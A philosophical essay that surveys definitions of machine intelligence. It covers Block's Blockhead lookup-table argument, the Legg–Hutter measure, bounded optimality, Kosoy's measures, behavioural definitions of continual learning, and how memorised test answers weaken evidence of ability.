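Block concludes that no capacity for behaviour is enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its behaviour also matters. Philosophers now call his machine Blockhead. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that Blockhead retrieves answers from a gigantic memory instead of processing questions flexibly and efficiently.

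The memory would have to be impossibly large. Block starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block also describes a tree-shaped version that stores one reply to each thing the other party might say. Only 50 of the 100 sentences can then vary freely, which reduces the number of complete conversations to 10^750.

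Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He suggests that a smaller version might even be feasible if it had a limited vocabulary, used some of Weizenbaum's tricks and aimed only to match an ordinary, easily bored person. But even with these limits, the machine would eventually become enormous as the conversation got longer.

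### Inner workings or the past?

Some of Block's examples make the machine's past seem important. He describes Jones, who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only passes each one's moves on to the other. Similarly, when the machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

In a footnote, however, Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because the problem is its extremely simple processing. By the same reasoning, two agents with the same policy and the same processing would be equally intelligent, even if one had trained for ten minutes and the other for ten years.

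Copying raises a similar problem for the view that intelligence depends partly on how an agent learned. Suppose an engineer copies the ten-year learner onto a second computer. The copy has had no training of its own. Anyone who holds this view must decide whether the original's ten years of training count for the copy, but the decision makes no difference to anything the copy will do.

Block doesn't require intelligent beings to think as humans do. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, whoever built it. Blockhead lacks the necessary "richness" of processing, but Block admits that he can't say much about what this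 richness is, so an examiner wouldn't know how to score it.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure called "intelligence density", which for a lookup table is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries divided by the number of bits stored. A table with 1,024 entries of 10 bits each has a density of 10/10,240, or about 0.001, and larger tables have lower densities. A Blockhead that covers every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words needs 10^400 entries, so its density is effectively zero. This matches Block's verdict, but Legg and Hutter's example of the clever rat with a small brain counts against scoring agents by how little they store.

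Another response to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Blockhead lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its processes. A machine that only types could, for instance, discuss umbrellas but never reach for one when it rained. Block tries to rule out this kind of response by extending the table to a robot. If the robot's eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, it can receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, so a table could in principle cover them all.

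### Does it matter how the agent does it?

Legg and Hutter accept that Block's challenge applies to their measure, as it does to any test of outward behaviour. They reply that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. An agent with a very high score can, by definition, solve a huge range of problems, which is the ability they want to measure.

In John Searle's "Chinese room", a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following instructions. Legg and Hutter say that if understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation, their score already includes the improvement, because it covers all such situations. If understanding never affects performance, they see no practical reason to care about it and aren't sure how to define it.

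This reply is consistent, and Block's argument doesn't refute it, because Block asks whether a machine thinks, while Legg and Hutter ask how much it can achieve. His argument is stronger as an account of the everyday word "intelligence", since most people would stop calling Jones a genius once they knew his method. But Jones would lose if he had to play one grandmaster alone, so his policy differs from a genius's. The example shows that a good performance can mislead us about what someone would do elsewhere, but not that two agents with the same behaviour everywhere can differ in intelligence.

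Blockhead has a similar limit, because its table runs out after an hour. Block answers that people have limits too, and that no human could pass a Turing test lasting 500 years. Under the Legg–Hutter formula, a finite table could still score very well if it covered the steps that account for most of the weight, as Leike's agent does by memorising AIXI's early moves.

### Limits on memory and time

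A middle position avoids Blockhead without examining anyone's past. It considers only agents that could run on a machine with limited memory and speed.

Block discusses a simple version of this idea, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It adds to the definition a requirement that an intelligent system keep its search from growing exponentially as the task gets longer. Block replies that adding this requirement already concedes his point, because it is a condition on inner processing. He also finds it ambiguous, since it could mean postponing exponential growth, which a modified Blockhead might do, or avoiding it altogether, which humans might fail to do.

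Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), make this more precise by distinguishing an agent's function, roughly its policy, from the program that produces it on a particular machine. The function includes timing, so if a program is still calculating when it should act, its action at that moment may be to do nothing. Many functions are therefore impossible in practice. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time.

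An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program for its machine would do better, on average, in a given set of environments. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits. Only finitely many programs fit in that memory, so at least one must be the best at tournament chess. Blockhead would not fit, because if each reply took 100 characters of 8 bits, the memory would hold about 84,000 replies, far too few to answer each of the 10^15 possible opening sentences.

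The best program depends on the machine. One of their examples is a mail sorter that must read each letter's address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has a two-second method with quality 0.2, a five-second method with quality 0.5 and a seven-second method with quality 0.7. If letters arrive every six seconds, the five-second method is best. On a machine twice as fast, the seven-second method would take 3.5 seconds and would be better.

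Once the machine is fixed, though, a program's value is the value of the function it implements. Two programs that do the same things at the same moments get the same score, whatever happens inside them. Bounded optimality excludes Blockhead, but it gives no reason to rank one feasible agent above another that behaves the same way. It also accepts one side of Block's dilemma, because a program that relied partly on a lookup table could be the best one for its machine.

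Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), combine bounded optimality with the Legg–Hutter measure. Their first version gives the agent a fixed number of computing steps per action and a fixed number of bits for its program and memory. They then remove the separation between the agent and its environment. The environment stores the agent's program, can change or destroy it, and does all its computing, much as the physical world does for a brain. The agent no longer needs a separate time limit, since the environment determines how much computing it gets.

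The only remaining limit is on the length of the agent's initial program, which Orseau and Ring compare to the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. Blockhead is too long to be an initial program, but a short program could build a large table later if its environment had enough storage. In one of their examples, the agent begins as a patch of cells in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent scores 1 for every step that a "heart" pattern inside it survives, so it may have to learn to avoid moving patterns that could destroy the heart.

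Two agents that would otherwise behave alike can earn different rewards because the environment can read the agent's program. Orseau and Ring note that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The lower reward reflects how the environment treats the agent and is not evidence of lower ability.

Orseau and Ring's framework also lets researchers ask what process probably produced an agent, whereas the usual framework assumes that the agent exists from the first step. Orseau and Ring raise this question but don't make the answer part of the score. The utility in their final formula depends on the whole sequence of the agent's states, so a designer could reward a particular path of learning, but the formula doesn't require it.

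### Kosoy's price for training

In an early post, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy lists several problems with the Legg–Hutter measure. One is that it sets no limit on computing. Kosoy credits Orseau and Ring with solving this by searching for the best program of at most n bits, which again excludes Blockhead. Another problem is that the measure is not feasible to compute, because it averages over all computable environments, and some of them take an enormous amount of computing to simulate. Kosoy argues that natural selection has only limited computing power, so if it favoured intelligence, there must be some feasible way to measure intelligence.

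Kosoy later asked how far a purely behavioural view could go, and proposed a measure that counts training separately. For each policy, it counts five things: the length of a program that produces the agent, the time and memory the finished agent needs, and the time and memory needed to prepare it, which Kosoy compares to training. The measure uses the logarithm of each time, so searching through about a million (2^20) possibilities adds roughly as much as storing 20 bits.

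A policy has an intelligence of at least g if, for some goal and some initial beliefs, every policy that achieves the goal at least as well satisfies:

**cost of policy ≥ cost of goal + cost of beliefs + g**

A policy therefore scores highly if its results are much harder to produce than the goal and beliefs are to describe. If the goal and beliefs together take 100 units to describe, and the simplest policy that does as well takes 1,000, g is at least 900. Any agent can be said to have the goal of doing exactly what it does, but that goal takes about as many units to describe as the policy itself, so it gives a g of about zero.

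Although the formula counts the resources needed for training, an agent's actual training doesn't affect its score. The score depends on the fewest resources anyone would need to produce a policy that does as well, so the ten-minute and ten-year learners get the same g if their policies are the same. Blockhead also gets the same g as a compact program with the same policy. Orseau and Ring's approach limits program length, which excludes Blockhead's table, whereas Kosoy's later measure doesn't depend on how the agent stores its policy.

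The later measure has the advantage of being less sensitive to the choice of universal machine. In the version that doesn't account for computing resources, changing the machine shifts g by at most a fixed amount and can't cause the complete reversals possible with the Legg–Hutter score.

### Can we recognise learning from behaviour?

If only behaviour counts, a definition of learning that refers only to behaviour would help. Abel and colleagues base theirs on their result that one can describe any agent as switching between other policies. They call the set of these policies a basis. An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it behaves like a single member of the basis. If that can never happen, the agent is a continual learner. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), which adopts the definition, describes the basis as a core set of fixed behaviours, such as a neural network with fixed weights.

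Suppose the two-lever box allows endless pulls and the basis contains two policies, "always left" and "always right". The quick learner switches at most once and then settles, so it learns and then stops. An agent that always alternates between the levers never settles on either policy, so it counts as a continual learner even though it ignores its rewards. But if we add the policy "start left and change levers every time" to the basis, the alternating agent follows that policy from the first pull and has nothing to learn.

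Abel and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on the basis. They conjecture that every definition of learning needs some arbitrary point of reference, but argue that in practice the choice is not really arbitrary. An engineer who builds a neural network of a certain size has already chosen a basis, namely all the possible settings of its weights. The training method then determines how the agent moves from one setting to another.

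This is a good defence for engineers who know how their agent works. An examiner who sees only behaviour has to choose a basis, much as Legg and Hutter have to choose a universal machine. If the examiner uses the same basis for every agent, agents with the same policy get the same verdict. Such agents can get different verdicts only if the examiner judges each by its own design, in which case the difference comes from their inner workings. Abel and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can determine in every case whether an agent ever settles on a member of the basis.

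The definition is most useful when the world keeps changing. In one experiment, agents moved around a grid that had ten versions with different walls and rewards. The version had a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing at each step, and the agents could not directly tell which one they were in. One program kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, while another gradually reduced the rate of its adjustments to zero. The program that kept adjusting earned more reward on average over 250 runs, as expected, because any fixed policy soon becomes outdated.

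*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the common assumption that learning means finding a solution and then stopping, as when a program masters Go or backgammon, and suggests treating learning as endless adaptation instead. This is a problem for scores based on final behaviour, since an agent that never stops adapting may have no final behaviour. The paper leaves open how to evaluate such agents and whether standard tools such as regret still apply.

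### A test with memorised answers

An agent's past can be useful evidence of its intelligence even if it is not part of what intelligence is. Suppose a test asks 20 questions from the 12-by-12 multiplication table. One agent knows how to multiply, while the other has memorised the table's 144 answers. Both get full marks. But *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that such a table doesn't include the answer to 13 × 12. The two agents have different policies, but the test was too narrow to show the difference.

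Full marks are much weaker evidence of ability if the examiner knows that the agent has seen the answers. Suppose the examiner initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent can multiply in general, and that an agent without this ability has a 1% chance of getting full marks by luck. If the agent hasn't seen the answers, full marks raise the probability that it can multiply to about 99%. An agent that has memorised them will get full marks whether or not it can multiply, so the probability stays at 50%.

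Knowing how an agent trained helps predict how well it will do because a test reveals only a small part of its policy. If the examiner could see the agent's answer to every possible question, knowing how it had trained would add nothing to the prediction.

Legg and Hutter make a similar distinction between definitions and tests, using randomness as their example. By definition, an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. Statisticians can test only for certain patterns, so a sequence may pass every test and still follow a pattern they didn't look for. If passing the tests were the definition, someone could construct a regular sequence that counted as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should improve their tests and keep the definition.

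Examiners often don't know what a model was trained on, but they can sometimes find out from its behaviour. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) describes a "header test", in which the examiner gives a language model the opening rows of a well-known data table, cut off partway through a row, and asks it to continue. If the model reproduces later rows that nobody could work out from the earlier ones, it has almost certainly memorised them, and the examiner has reason to test it on newer data.

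Evidence from earlier in an agent's training can also mislead. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes research on a model that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 gives 2. The model first memorised answers, then learned a general method, and finally lost the parts it had used for memorising. An examiner who knew only about the first stage would have underestimated the finished model. Testing it on new questions or examining its inner workings would have given better evidence.

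The ten-minute learner may seem more intelligent than the ten-year learner for a similar reason: we expect it to learn the next game faster. If it does, their policies differ after all, and an examiner can show this by giving both agents a new game. If they learn every new game equally fast, the ten-year learner may have had a bad teacher or only one lesson a year. An examiner with copies of both agents saved before training can check this by giving the copies the same lessons.
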